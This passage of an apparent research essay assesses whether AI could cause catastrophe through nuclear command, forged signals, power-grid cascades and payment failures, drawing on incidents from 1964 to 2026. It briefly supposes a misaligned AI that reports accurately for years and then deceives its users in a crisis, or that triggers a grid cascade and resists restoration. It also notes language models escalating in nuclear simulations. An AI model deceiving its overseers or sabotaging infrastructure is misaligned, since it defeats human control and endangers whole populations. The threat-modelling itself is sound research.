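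Verification would be hard even with a good definition. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show what software an early-warning centre runs. Inspectors would need access to some of a state's most secret systems, and the state could change the software after they left. Perry World House nonetheless thinks that agreement may be easier to reach on the use of AI in nuclear forces than on other parts of nuclear or AI policy. That is plausible for a simple pledge to keep launches under human control, since a government that never meant to automate them would give up little by making it. Governments would give up more if they accepted limits on useful analytical tools.

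The promises also do not clearly limit AI in early warning, analysis or advice. The 2022 wording comes closest because it refers to "informing" a decision, but a human arguably still controls that step if an analyst reads an AI's summary and forwards it.

The use of AI for these purposes is growing. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state planned to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. By March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces was calling AI "integral" to his command's mission, for analysing and interpreting large amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Humans can still make every launch decision when AI is used this way, but AI then helps produce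 the information that reaches them.

Shanahan worries that leaders may not know AI has shaped the information they see, because ordinary sensors and networks also feed into nuclear command. An analyst might use a language model for a report unrelated to nuclear weapons, and a nuclear planner might later rely on that report. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would help when AI is used directly in an assessment, but a passage that has gone through several reports may no longer show where it came from.

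### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Relying on a machine that is usually right is often sensible, since checking takes time, but people in this habit may also trust the machine in the rare case where it is wrong. Shanahan expects stress, ambiguity and short deadlines to make the tendency worse, and a nuclear alert would involve all three.

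Trusting an AI because of its overall accuracy is especially dangerous in missile warning, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI examines sensor data once an hour and wrongly reports an attack once in 100,000 checks. It is right 99.999 per cent of the time, so officers would come to rely on it. Over eighty years it would still raise about seven false alarms, and if nobody attacked during those years, every alarm would be false. An officer who judged an alarm by the system's overall accuracy would be almost certain that missiles were coming, but the rarity of attacks is a reason to suspect a fault.

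The example covers only honest mistakes, which engineers can study and partly correct. A misaligned AI might report accurately for years and mislead its users only in a crisis. People would then believe the false report because of the AI's good record.

The options a leader sees can also bias the decision. Kimball warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of responses that leave out more creative solutions. A leader might reject every option and ask for another, but that takes time and some confidence that another exists.

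### Language models as leaders

Researchers at King's College London ran simulations in 2026 in which language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers during a crisis. The models often escalated, and they were willing to threaten and use nuclear weapons. Critics object that no state would delegate that choice to a language model. This seems right as an objection to treating the simulations as a forecast, because every relevant government promise is to keep humans in control of nuclear launch, and leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep that authority.

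The results are more relevant to AI advice. A military staff could use a similar model to predict an enemy's reaction or draft options, and a tendency to escalate might then affect a decision that a human formally made. The evidence for this is indirect, because a model playing a leader in a game may behave differently from one that an officer has asked for a balanced assessment. Researchers could test this better by putting human decision-makers in the simulation, giving some of them AI advice, and checking whether it changed their choices.

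### How much protection a launch pledge gives

If states keep their promises, a misaligned AI cannot launch nuclear weapons on its own decision, because no government will have given it the authority. This is a useful safeguard because it keeps the most dangerous weapons from an AI that has no other way of influencing people.

How well human control protects against false information depends on whether the person has evidence besides what the AI provides. Suppose one false warning in a hundred gets past an AI system, and one in a hundred would also get past an officer working from separate sensors. If the two fail independently, only one in 10,000 gets past both. If the officer sees only what the AI provides, the figure stays close to one in a hundred. Both arrangements have a human in the loop and would satisfy the Biden–Xi wording.

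Some of Kimball's other proposals would address this weakness better than a repeated pledge. He wants states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. That would give leaders time to look for contrary evidence. He also proposes regular reports and independent audits on the use of AI in nuclear operations, and automatic "firebreaks" in command systems that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear escalation. Even if a firebreak stopped a machine from sending an order, a president could still believe a false report, which is the step in a catalytic war that a weak AI has the best chance of influencing.

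## When has a false or forged signal caused a real overreaction?

False information put Pakistan's air force on its highest alert in 2008, and it has moved share or oil prices within minutes several times. No false signal has led to a nuclear war, but one helped to bring the United States fully into the Vietnam War. In August 1964, a mistaken report of a second attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin led to air strikes on North Vietnam and a congressional resolution that opened the way to wider fighting. Honest mistakes matter here as well as forgeries, because a forger could imitate whatever made the mistakes convincing.

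### Forgeries

The nearest thing to a catalytic war so far began on 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attacks on Mumbai, when a man phoned the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and said he was India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, officials should have taken down his number and message, consulted the foreign ministry and called back. Senior staff skipped these steps because of the crisis and put him through. The caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory replies and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted against the people behind the attacks.

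Pakistani fighter jets began patrolling with live ammunition. The prime minister hurried back to the capital, and a security official talked of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, phoned the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night, and he denied making the call. The alarm lasted about 24 hours.

Other evidence had made the call seem genuine. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) reported that Pakistan's information minister insisted the call came from a verified number at India's foreign ministry. An Indian official told American diplomats on 1 December that Mukherjee had made the call, but corrected herself two days later, according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. A year later, investigators told Dawn that the caller was Omar Saeed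 Sheikh, a jailed Pakistani militant who wanted to raise tensions between the two countries. If they were right, a prisoner used a telephone to convince a nuclear-armed government that its neighbour might be about to attack, although Pakistan did not attack first.

Forgeries have also moved financial markets. On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Share prices plunged, and KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices recovered within minutes, after the agency and the White House denied the story. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out that the message never appeared on the agency's own news wire. That gave careful traders a reason to doubt it, though traders who stop to check may lose money to those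 who act immediately.

Share prices dipped and then recovered on 22 May 2023 after a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. The dip was small enough that the image may not have caused all of it. SiliconANGLE's *Stock market wobbles after AI-generated image of Pentagon explosion* (2023) reports that verified accounts spread the image, including that of the Russian state network RT. PolitiFact journalist Kertscher writes that the building in the picture was not the Pentagon and that local authorities exposed the hoax within 20 minutes.

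The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 produced many more forgeries. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) describes false reports of a coup in Pakistan, a synthetic video of its prime minister conceding defeat and a forged government letter about a radiation leak. At least ten Indian news channels also picked up a false story from social media that the Indian navy had attacked Karachi's port, according to ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025). A post on the port's own account then reported heavy damage, but the port says hackers wrote it.

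Khan and colleagues argue that such falsehoods fed the escalation. They may have inflamed public opinion, but it is hard to name a military decision that any of them caused. The two armed forces were already exchanging real strikes. Many of the fakes were also claims of success for the audience's own side, which could make a ceasefire less popular but do not look like an incoming attack. The governments still agreed to a ceasefire within days.

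Fakes again spread widely during the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. BBC journalists found AI-generated footage and satellite images with hundreds of millions of views, according to Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*. President Donald Trump said he had seen one clip in which the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln appeared to be burning, and had phoned a general to check, who told him that the ship was unharmed (Yeni Safak's *Trump claims Iran used AI to fake footage of US carrier*).

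### Honest errors

Faulty computers gave both superpowers false warnings of attack during the Cold War. The best-known alarm since then was caused by a real rocket. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a launch from Norway whose path resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile. Scientists had launched the rocket to study the northern lights and had given advance notice, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

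A former CIA official called this incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects Western and Russian accounts, and several of the Russian ones are much less alarming. Officers realised within minutes that the rocket posed no threat. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, but Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm ever reached him. Podvig finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. He says Russia's system is not designed to launch in response to a single missile, and he rates the danger at 3 out of 10. His account seems more credible because he spoke to people who knew how the system worked, but it is still partly inference.

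On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told residents by phone and broadcast that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The employee who sent the alert had mistaken an exercise for a real attack, according to McGinnis (2018) in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, her Senate testimony for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The recording that started the exercise included the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL", but also the word "exercise", repeated three times. No one else on duty misunderstood, so requiring a second person's approval would have stopped the alert.

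Phone companies relayed the message within seconds and had no discretion to question it. Some broadcasters failed to pass it on because they had not set their equipment to forward alerts automatically. Officials treated that as a fault to correct, which makes sense for genuine alerts but removes a place where a false one might stop. Many residents panicked, and some also tried to check whether the alert was true. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, a study of tweets about the alert, quotes people asking whether the threat was real and why it was not on the news. The agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert. It took 13 minutes to deny the threat on social media and 38 to send a correction through the alert system, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

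Two recent errors moved markets much further than the hackers had. On 7 April 2025, while shares were plunging over Trump's new tariffs, accounts on X claimed that his adviser Kevin Hassett had said a 90-day pause was under consideration. Hassett had only given a noncommittal answer when asked about a pause (Czopek, 2025, *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*). Shares soared, and the business channel CNBC mentioned the headline to explain the rise, which gave more investors a reason to buy. The White House denied the story, and the episode was over in less than half an hour (AP, 2025, *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets*).

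The second error came from the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who posted on 10 March 2026, during the Iran war, that the navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. No escort had taken place, but the post made oil prices collapse because traders had expected the strait to stay closed for a long time. Wright deleted the post within minutes and later called it a miscommunication in his department, as reported in Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026).

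### What the effective signals had in common

Most of the signals that people acted on came, or seemed to come, through a channel they trusted. They usually arrived during a crisis, when the news was believable and waiting felt dangerous or expensive. The market cases are the easiest to compare because prices roughly measure the reaction.

| False report | Apparent source | Conditions at the time | Largest move reported | Figure from |
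|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Verified Twitter accounts | Calm | Shares down 0.3% | Los Angeles Times |
| White House explosions, 2013 | Major news agency | No market crisis | Shares down 1% | KQED |
| Tariff pause, 2025 | Presidential adviser | Market slump | Shares up over 7% | Roberts |
| Tanker escort, 2026 | Energy secretary | War and oil shortage | Oil down as much as 19% | Roytburg |

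The reaction was larger when the source was more official and the conditions more tense, but these are only four cases. Oil prices were also already swinging wildly before Wright's post, and tariffs and blocked shipping affect company profits and oil supplies more directly than an explosion does.

In the Norwegian rocket case, by contrast, the operators stayed calm even though the warning came from Russia's own radar and they had very little time. Relations with the United States were fairly good, and a lone missile made little sense as the start of a war. A trusted channel and a short deadline may therefore not be enough to cause an overreaction when the message is implausible.

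Apart from the air strikes of 1964, the steps people took were also reversible. Traders can buy back shares, and an air force can stand down. A leader deciding whether to fire a nuclear missile has much more reason to doubt the signal, so the fact that false reports easily move markets is only weak evidence that one could easily start a nuclear war.

### How typical these cases are

It is hard to estimate how often a well-designed forgery works, because most hoaxes have no noticeable effect and people remember the few that do. Suppose, for illustration, that five hoaxes sent through trusted channels succeeded and became famous. The success rate for such hoaxes would be 50 per cent if five others had failed and 1 per cent if 495 had, and the famous cases alone can't show which is right.

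The man who called Zardari also tried to reach Rice, but American checks on callers stopped him, Dawn reported. This is one of the few recorded cases of a forged signal failing. The caller had the same story and the same crisis to exploit, so the checks probably made the difference. Pakistan tightened its own procedures afterwards.

Many people who make fakes are not trying to cause an overreaction. Ward (2026), in *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war*, attributes some of the false material to state propaganda and some to individuals who earn money from views. The fact that their fakes have not started a wider war is therefore weak evidence about what a forger determined to start one could do.

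An AI could make far more attempts than a prisoner with a telephone, so even a low success rate might be enough. But repeated messages through one channel can lose their effect. *Why oil markets are ignoring Trump's "truths"* (Davis and Geman, 2026) compared oil prices in the five minutes before and after each of Trump's posts about the Iran war, and found that prices reacted less and less. A forger who repeatedly used one trusted channel would probably also get weaker reactions over time.

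### How well people recognise synthetic media

Events in 2025 and 2026 suggest that people are often slow to recognise synthetic voice and video during a crisis. In May 2025 a doctored video showed a Pakistani military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two jets. Journalists have more practice at checking than most viewers, but Indian newspapers still published stories based on the video and later removed them, according to the fact-checking site Alt News.

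Labels on social media were unreliable too. Only 73 of the 437 X posts that Khan and colleagues examined carried a Community Note, a correction written by other users. An AI-generated image of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi reached 9.6 million views without one. ISD found no note on the two most popular posts of the Chaudhry video, whereas a fake video of Trump from the same period got one in less than a day. ISD suggests that Chaudhry's lower profile made the forgery harder to confirm. The same would be true of most generals and officials a forger might imitate. Users also asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check claims, but some of its verifications came days late.

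These figures measure labelling rather than belief, since many viewers may have recognised a fake that nobody labelled. They also cover only some of the deception, because a convincing fake need not involve AI. *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire* (Duke, 2026) reports that a clip said to show the ship burning apparently came from a video game and had been online since June 2025. AI-detection software might classify it as genuine.

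Officials can expose a fake message by checking it through a second channel, even if the fake itself is convincing. Rice did this when she telephoned Mukherjee, and Trump did it when he telephoned a general. If Zardari's staff had called back on a number they already had, the quality of the impersonation would not have mattered. Better synthetic voices are therefore most dangerous where officials have no time to call back or no longer do so routinely.

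### What a correction cannot undo

A correction helps only if it arrives before somebody does something irreversible. If one of the Pakistani jets had shot down an Indian aircraft in 2008, Mukherjee's denial could not have undone the crew's deaths, and India would have had a real attack to respond to.

A false signal can produce real evidence of danger even if no one shoots. The hoax call put Pakistan's forces on real alert, and Indian officers who saw armed patrols could have taken them for preparations to attack. If India had gone on alert in response, that would have seemed to Pakistan to confirm the original threat. Exposing the hoax removes the first reason for alarm, but each side still has to see the other's forces stand down.

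Corrections that seem quick may also be too slow for a nuclear decision. Hawaii's emergency agency took 38 minutes to correct its false alert through the official system, longer than a missile takes to fly between Russia and the United States. Military commanders would rely on their own sensors rather than a phone alert, but a forgery inside the warning system would leave them only a few minutes to detect it.

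A false alarm can also make people ignore later, real ones, even if it is corrected. An FCC statement warned that the false missile alert in Hawaii had damaged the credibility of emergency messages, which could be dangerous in a real emergency.

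## How can a small disturbance black out a power grid?

A power grid can collapse without anyone making a decision. When one line or power station fails, the rest of the grid has to take over its load immediately. If that overloads other equipment, automatic switches disconnect the equipment to protect it, which shifts even more load onto whatever is still running. When failures spread this way, it is called a *cascading failure*. In 2025, a cascading failure in Spain and Portugal cut off power to more than 50 million people in less than 90 seconds.

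### Why failures spread

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes two facts about electricity that explain most of how a small disturbance can black out a grid. Storing electricity in large quantities is expensive, so generators have to produce nearly all of it at the instant customers use it. Operators also can't easily control its route, because it flows along every available path, with more of it on the paths that have less resistance. When a line disconnects, its power moves to the other lines whether or not they have the capacity to carry it.

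Generators slow down if they produce less power than customers use, and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal value (60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe). A large drop can damage turbines, so automatic systems cut off blocks of customers, which engineers call *load shedding*. A line that carries too much power heats up, stretches and sags. Protective switches called relays disconnect the line if it overloads or touches something.

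To see how much the starting load matters, suppose four equal lines run side by side and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW).

| Total load | Load per line with four lines | Load per line after one fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 MW | 70 MW | 93 MW | The other three lines cope |
| 320 MW | 80 MW | 107 MW | The other three lines overload and disconnect |

In the second case, customers lose all 320 MW after the failure of one line that carried 80 MW. If an automatic system had immediately cut 20 MW of demand, the three remaining lines would have carried 100 MW each and kept supplying the other 300 MW.

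If N equal lines, each with capacity C, carry a total load L and one fails, each of the others carries L/(N−1). They survive if this is no more than C, so L can be at most (N−1)C. Since the full capacity is NC, the lines survive one loss only if operators load them to at most (N−1)/N of capacity, which is 75 per cent for four lines and 90 per cent for ten.

Real grids have unequal lines in a tangled network, so operators use computer simulations instead of this formula, but they follow the same idea. Under the *N−1 criterion*, they must run the grid so that it can survive the loss of its most important generator or line. After a loss, the 2004 North American rules gave them 30 minutes to prepare for the next one. In the example with 280 MW, the three remaining lines could survive a second loss only if they carried at most 200 MW in total, so operators would have half an hour to reroute or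 shed 80 MW.

The N−1 criterion works well against independent faults, because two of them rarely happen within the same half hour. It protects the grid much less well when one cause makes several components fail, such as a storm, a software fault or an attack like those on Ukraine's grid.

### The sizes of blackouts

Most disturbances don't spread, but a few grow into enormous blackouts. Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues found that the sizes of real blackouts roughly follow a power law, so very large ones are much more common than a bell curve would predict. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) collects estimates of the exponent, which describes how quickly blackouts become rarer as their size increases. The estimates range from 1.3 to 2.0 for North America between 1984 and 1998, and seven years of European data gave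 1.7. With an exponent of 1.7, blackouts at least ten times a given size are still about a fifth as common as blackouts of at least that size.

Taken literally, exponents this low would make the average blackout infinitely large. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) notes that methods focused on the largest events give a finite average, so the worst blackouts are rarer than the simple fit suggests. A cascade also can't black out more than the grid it happens in. The 2003 blackout affected about a tenth of the load on North America's eastern grid and didn't reach the separate western and Texan grids.

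Researchers disagree about why blackout sizes follow this pattern. Carreras and Dobson suggest that rising demand uses up spare capacity and blackouts prompt upgrades, so the grid settles near a critical point where small failures spread. If they are right, new capacity may reduce the risk only until demand catches up. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes* instead traces the pattern to city sizes, which also follow a power law, so a blackout is huge when it includes a huge city. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model*, discuss simulations with a different pattern, in which almost all cascades are either very small or very large. They find that the pattern depends on how much overload the lines tolerate and on the rules by which overloaded lines fail.

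### Which disturbances become large

*Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (Yang, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017) simulated cascades across the United States and southern Canada, using 46 snapshots of the grid from different years, seasons and levels of demand. Each simulation removed three lines at random and calculated which others would overheat. Under any given conditions, well under 1 per cent of lines were vulnerable to overload. In Texas, the average was 48 lines out of 7,637. Large cascades usually began close to the vulnerable lines.

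Defenders could prevent many failures by upgrading a small number of lines, though Yang and colleagues warn that upgrades might create new weak lines elsewhere. The finding is less useful to an attacker than it sounds, because the vulnerable lines changed with conditions and hardly any were vulnerable in every snapshot. The average size of a cascade also varied by a factor of ten to a hundred between snapshots, so the same three failures could do nothing one day and black out a region on another. The grid data also came from a US regulator under a non-disclosure agreement.

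*Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) gives good reasons to doubt that an attacker could plan a blackout using only a public map of the grid. When part of a grid fails, current redistributes according to the laws of electrical circuits, so it may overload something distant while a neighbour of the failed part ends up carrying nothing. Many researchers had instead modelled the grid as a simple network of points and links, and assumed that a failed point's load moves to its neighbours.

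Hines and colleagues compared map-based measures of damage with a simulation of power flows in 40 areas of the eastern US grid. The two showed similar trends when averaged over many runs, but for individual failures, the correlation between the size of the simulated blackout and the share of generators cut off on the map was only 0.48. Many failures that cut less than a tenth of generator connections on the map caused very large blackouts in the simulation. The simulation also contradicted an earlier map-based study's surprising claim about which parts of the US grid were most dangerous to lose, which had drawn attention from the government and the press.

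Both simulations are heavily simplified, focusing on overloaded lines and leaving out voltage problems, so neither would have predicted the blackout in Spain. But they suggest that a weak AI outside the grid would struggle to cause a large cascade on purpose, even though large cascades sometimes happen by accident. Causing one deliberately would be much easier for an AI that an operator had already given a role in the control room, because it could see the grid's current condition.

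### The north-eastern United States and Canada, 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began on a warm but otherwise ordinary afternoon in northern Ohio, in the part of the grid run by the utility FirstEnergy. At 14:14 FirstEnergy's control-room computers began to fail, and its operators stopped receiving alarms. Between 15:05 and 15:57, three of its high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and from 15:39 the smaller lines in the area began to fail as well.

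Another major line disconnected at 16:05:57, and after that the failure spread too fast for anyone to stop. Lines and power stations shut down across Ohio and Michigan. At 16:10:45 the north-east broke away from the rest of the eastern grid. Within about a minute the north-east had split into electrical islands, most of which generated too little or too much power for their customers.

About 50 million people lost power. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion, and Canada's economic output fell by 0.7 per cent that month.

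The Task Force concluded that the blackout was preventable. Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) lists the causes it identified as operator error, poor line maintenance and a local shortage of reactive power, which grids need to hold their voltage steady. Operators had an hour between the loss of the first of the three lines and the point where the cascade became uncontrollable, twice as long as the rules gave them to make the grid secure again. They didn't use the time because a computer fault kept them from knowing they were in trouble. The fault did no physical damage itself, but it was an important part of the disaster.

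### Spain and Portugal, 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was the first known case of a European grid collapsing because its voltage was too high. A grid's voltage rises when there is too much reactive power and falls when there is too little. Reactive power is energy that moves in and out of the electric and magnetic fields around equipment without doing useful work. Heavily loaded lines consume it and lightly loaded lines produce it, so a grid with lightly loaded lines needs generators or special equipment to absorb the excess.

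The European grid operators' association, ENTSO-E, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators, led by two people from unaffected countries. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the sequence the panel established:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators calm it by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage |
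| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb. Large solar and wind plants reduce output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
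| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails and the system collapses |

Every generator that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and made the next one more likely. According to Digital Substation's figures, the transformer near Granada was carrying power equal to about 1 per cent of the 31,500 MW that customers in Spain and Portugal eventually lost. The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the transformer failed.

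The panel found no single cause. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in most of Europe, and some generators were only required to stay connected up to 435. Others disconnected at lower voltages because their owners had set the protection wrongly. Under Spanish rules, renewable plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output and didn't adjust it when the voltage changed. Equipment that could have absorbed more was idle, and operators had to switch it on by hand. Some of the early disconnections remain unexplained.

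Load shedding worked as its designers intended but didn't help. They had planned for a shortage of generation, where cutting off customers restores the balance between supply and demand. Cutting off customers can make high voltage worse, because their equipment also absorbs reactive power.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the company that runs Spain's grid, said the events went far beyond the N−1 criterion. That is true if every disconnection counts as a separate event, but earlier disconnections caused most of the later ones, and the criterion exists to stop one loss from leading to others. The company also has an obvious interest in describing the event as more than its grid was required to withstand. The panel's simulations suggest a larger reserve for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

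The Sun (Malaysia) reported that Damian Cortinas, chair of ENTSO-E's board, said nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack. The case still matters for the argument about weak AI because it shows a limit of human supervision. Alert operators could have stepped in in Ohio, but even perfectly informed operators in Spain would have had only seconds to act, and the panel wants automatic controls to do the switching. Automatic switching is sensible engineering, but it also gives software more authority over the grid.

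### Getting the power back

Restarting a blacked-out grid is slow because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with a *black start*, using the few stations that can start without outside power. Each supplies a small island of lines and customers, and operators gradually expand the islands and join them. As they add customers, they have to add generation to match, or the island collapses.

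Spain had eight such islands running three hours after the blackout, according to Power Peak Digest. Attempts to start islands in several other regions failed, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones, with help from the links to France and Morocco. Telephone systems failed at some power stations and local networks, and small solar plants that nobody could control made the islands unstable. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00, roughly 12 and 16 hours after the collapse. The panel recommends realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of backup communications.

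These recoveries were quick because the equipment was still intact. The relays that spread a cascade by disconnecting lines and generators also protect them from damage. William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic attack, told a House Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2008 that nothing in the power system broke in the 2003 blackout because the protective circuits worked (*Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack*, 2009).

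A blackout lasting months would require physical damage to many parts that are hard to replace. Large transformers, which raise and lower voltage, are the usual worry. At the same hearing, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett said that the United States didn't make them and would need about a year and a half to buy them abroad. That figure is old, and waiting times depend heavily on how many other buyers are waiting. Utilities keep enough spares for ordinary failures. In a hypothetical case, a country with 20 suitable spares could replace 15 destroyed transformers as fast as crews could move and install them, but if it lost 200, it would have to wait for factories to make the other 180.

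Triggering a cascade is therefore very different from causing a long blackout. If an AI only triggered a cascade, operators would probably restore power within days and start looking for the AI. To keep the power off, it would have to destroy equipment in many places or defeat repeated attempts to restore power, including those by crews who could switch equipment by hand.

### Would a year without power kill most Americans?

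The widely repeated claim that a year-long national blackout would kill up to 90 per cent of the US population goes back to a novel, *One Second After*. Bartlett, who had read it before publication, described it at the 2008 hearing. In the novel, a nuclear weapon explodes high above the United States, its electromagnetic pulse (EMP) destroys electrical equipment across the country, and 90 per cent of the population is dead a year later. Bartlett asked Graham whether this was realistic, and Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range."

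The commission feared mass death independently of the novel. Another commissioner, Wood, had earlier said that more than a year without power would kill tens of millions of people and perhaps many more, as quoted in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*. But the 90 per cent figure seems to have entered the debate through Bartlett's question, and it then lost its connection with the book. Pry (2014) told Congress that an electromagnetic catastrophe could kill nine in ten Americans. According to Power Magazine, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, later testified that there were two estimates, two-thirds dead and 90 per cent dead, and cited the commission's 2008 report for both. The commission's own later *Executive Report on Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2018) refers more vaguely to a threat to the survival of a majority of the population.

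Graham reasoned that a basically rural economy might support about 30 million people, though he admitted that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million losing its infrastructure. His figure is a rough comparison with the past and doesn't rest on a model of food, water, disease or repair. It may be too low, since about 50 million people lived in the United States in 1880, before the country had a significant power grid. Even if 50 million survived, however, five in six people would die. The estimate's larger weakness is its assumption that for a whole year people would restore almost nothing, receive little help from abroad and find few ways to adapt.

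Real blackouts, by contrast, lead to estimates that are too low. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2017), which treats EMP as an existential threat, says that the 2003 blackout contributed to at least 11 deaths. At 11 deaths a day, about 4,000 people would die in a year, which is surely far too low. Hospitals and water pumps can run on backup generators only until the fuel runs out, and Graham accepted that an average city has about three days' food. The death rate would rise sharply once supplies failed, but nobody knows how far.

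Puerto Rico is a better comparison. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, some parts of the island had no grid power for most of a year. The storm and its aftermath killed thousands of people out of a population of more than three million, a terrible toll but far from most of the population. But the island had help from a mainland with a working grid, while a country blacked out from coast to coast would have to rely on foreign help and its own repairs. Tens of millions of people could die in such a blackout, but the evidence for any particular number is very weak.

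The claim also depends on the cause Graham and Bartlett were discussing, a nuclear explosion that would wreck control systems, transformers and perhaps vehicles across the country at once. Whether an explosion would do that much damage is disputed, and they attack the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, in their opinion piece for its analysis of the threat. An ordinary cascade does none of this damage, so the 90 per cent figure does not apply to a blackout like those of 2003 and 2025.

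Even if the figure were right, the roughly 300 million American deaths would be only about a quarter of the 1.2 billion in Bostrom's definition of devastation. To meet that definition, the blackout would have to cause famine or collapse in other countries too, or halve the world's economic output for more than a decade. The United States produces only about a quarter of that output.

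## What happens if payment and settlement systems stop?

Payment failures can cascade, as power line failures do. If a large bank stops sending money, the banks that expected it may be unable to make their own payments, and the shortage spreads to banks that had no dealings with the first one. Past disruptions have been short mainly because a central bank can create money and lend it within hours, which nobody can do with electricity or transformers.

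### How money moves between banks

When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the two banks have to settle with each other. For large sums, they often move money between their accounts at the central bank. American banks use Fedwire, which belongs to the Federal Reserve (the Fed) and settles each payment separately, immediately and finally. Fedwire carries more than $4.7 trillion a day on average, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services, so it moves the equivalent of a year's American economic output in about seven working days. The euro area's T2 and Britain's CHAPS do the same job.

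Other systems reduce the cash banks need by *netting*, or offsetting payments against each other so that banks transfer only the difference. CHIPS, a private network for large dollar payments, handled $2.014 trillion a day in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *CHIPS Payment System Gained 9% in Average Daily Value in 2025*. CLS does something similar for foreign exchange and handled about $1.7 trillion a day in 2018. Wages and household bills mostly travel in batches through automated clearing houses. These payments total far less, and the Federal Reserve reports that it processed $188.4 billion of them a day in 2025.

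Buyers and sellers of securities risk delivering their side of a trade and getting nothing in return. Clearing houses reduce this risk by standing between the two and guaranteeing the trade. Settlement systems also use *delivery versus payment*, in which the security and the money change hands at the same time. The Fed's system for government securities moved about $2.6 trillion a day in 2025 (Federal Reserve Financial Services, *Fedwire® Securities Service*, 2026).

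Messaging networks such as Swift carry instructions but no money. A bank that loses its connection still has its funds but can't easily tell other banks what to do with them. When a technical fault cut the Bank of New York Mellon off from Swift, the bank asked the Fed to keep Fedwire open longer, PYMNTS reported.

### Why banks need incoming payments

In August 2001 American banks sent each other more than $1.6 trillion a day over Fedwire while holding only about $15 billion at the Fed. They could do this because they used incoming payments to fund outgoing ones, so each dollar changed hands more than 100 times a day (McAndrews and Potter 2002, *Liquidity Effects of the Events of September 11, 2001*).

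Suppose the first of three banks owes the second 100, the second owes the third 100, and the third owes the first 100. Only the first bank has any cash, and it has 100. The first pays the second, the second pays the third, and the third pays the first. They have settled 300 of debt with 100 of cash, which ends up back at the first bank. Now suppose the second bank can receive money but can't send it.

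| Situation | Debts settled | Where the original 100 ends up |
|---|---|---|
| All three banks can pay | 300 | First bank |
| The second bank can't send | 100 | Second bank |
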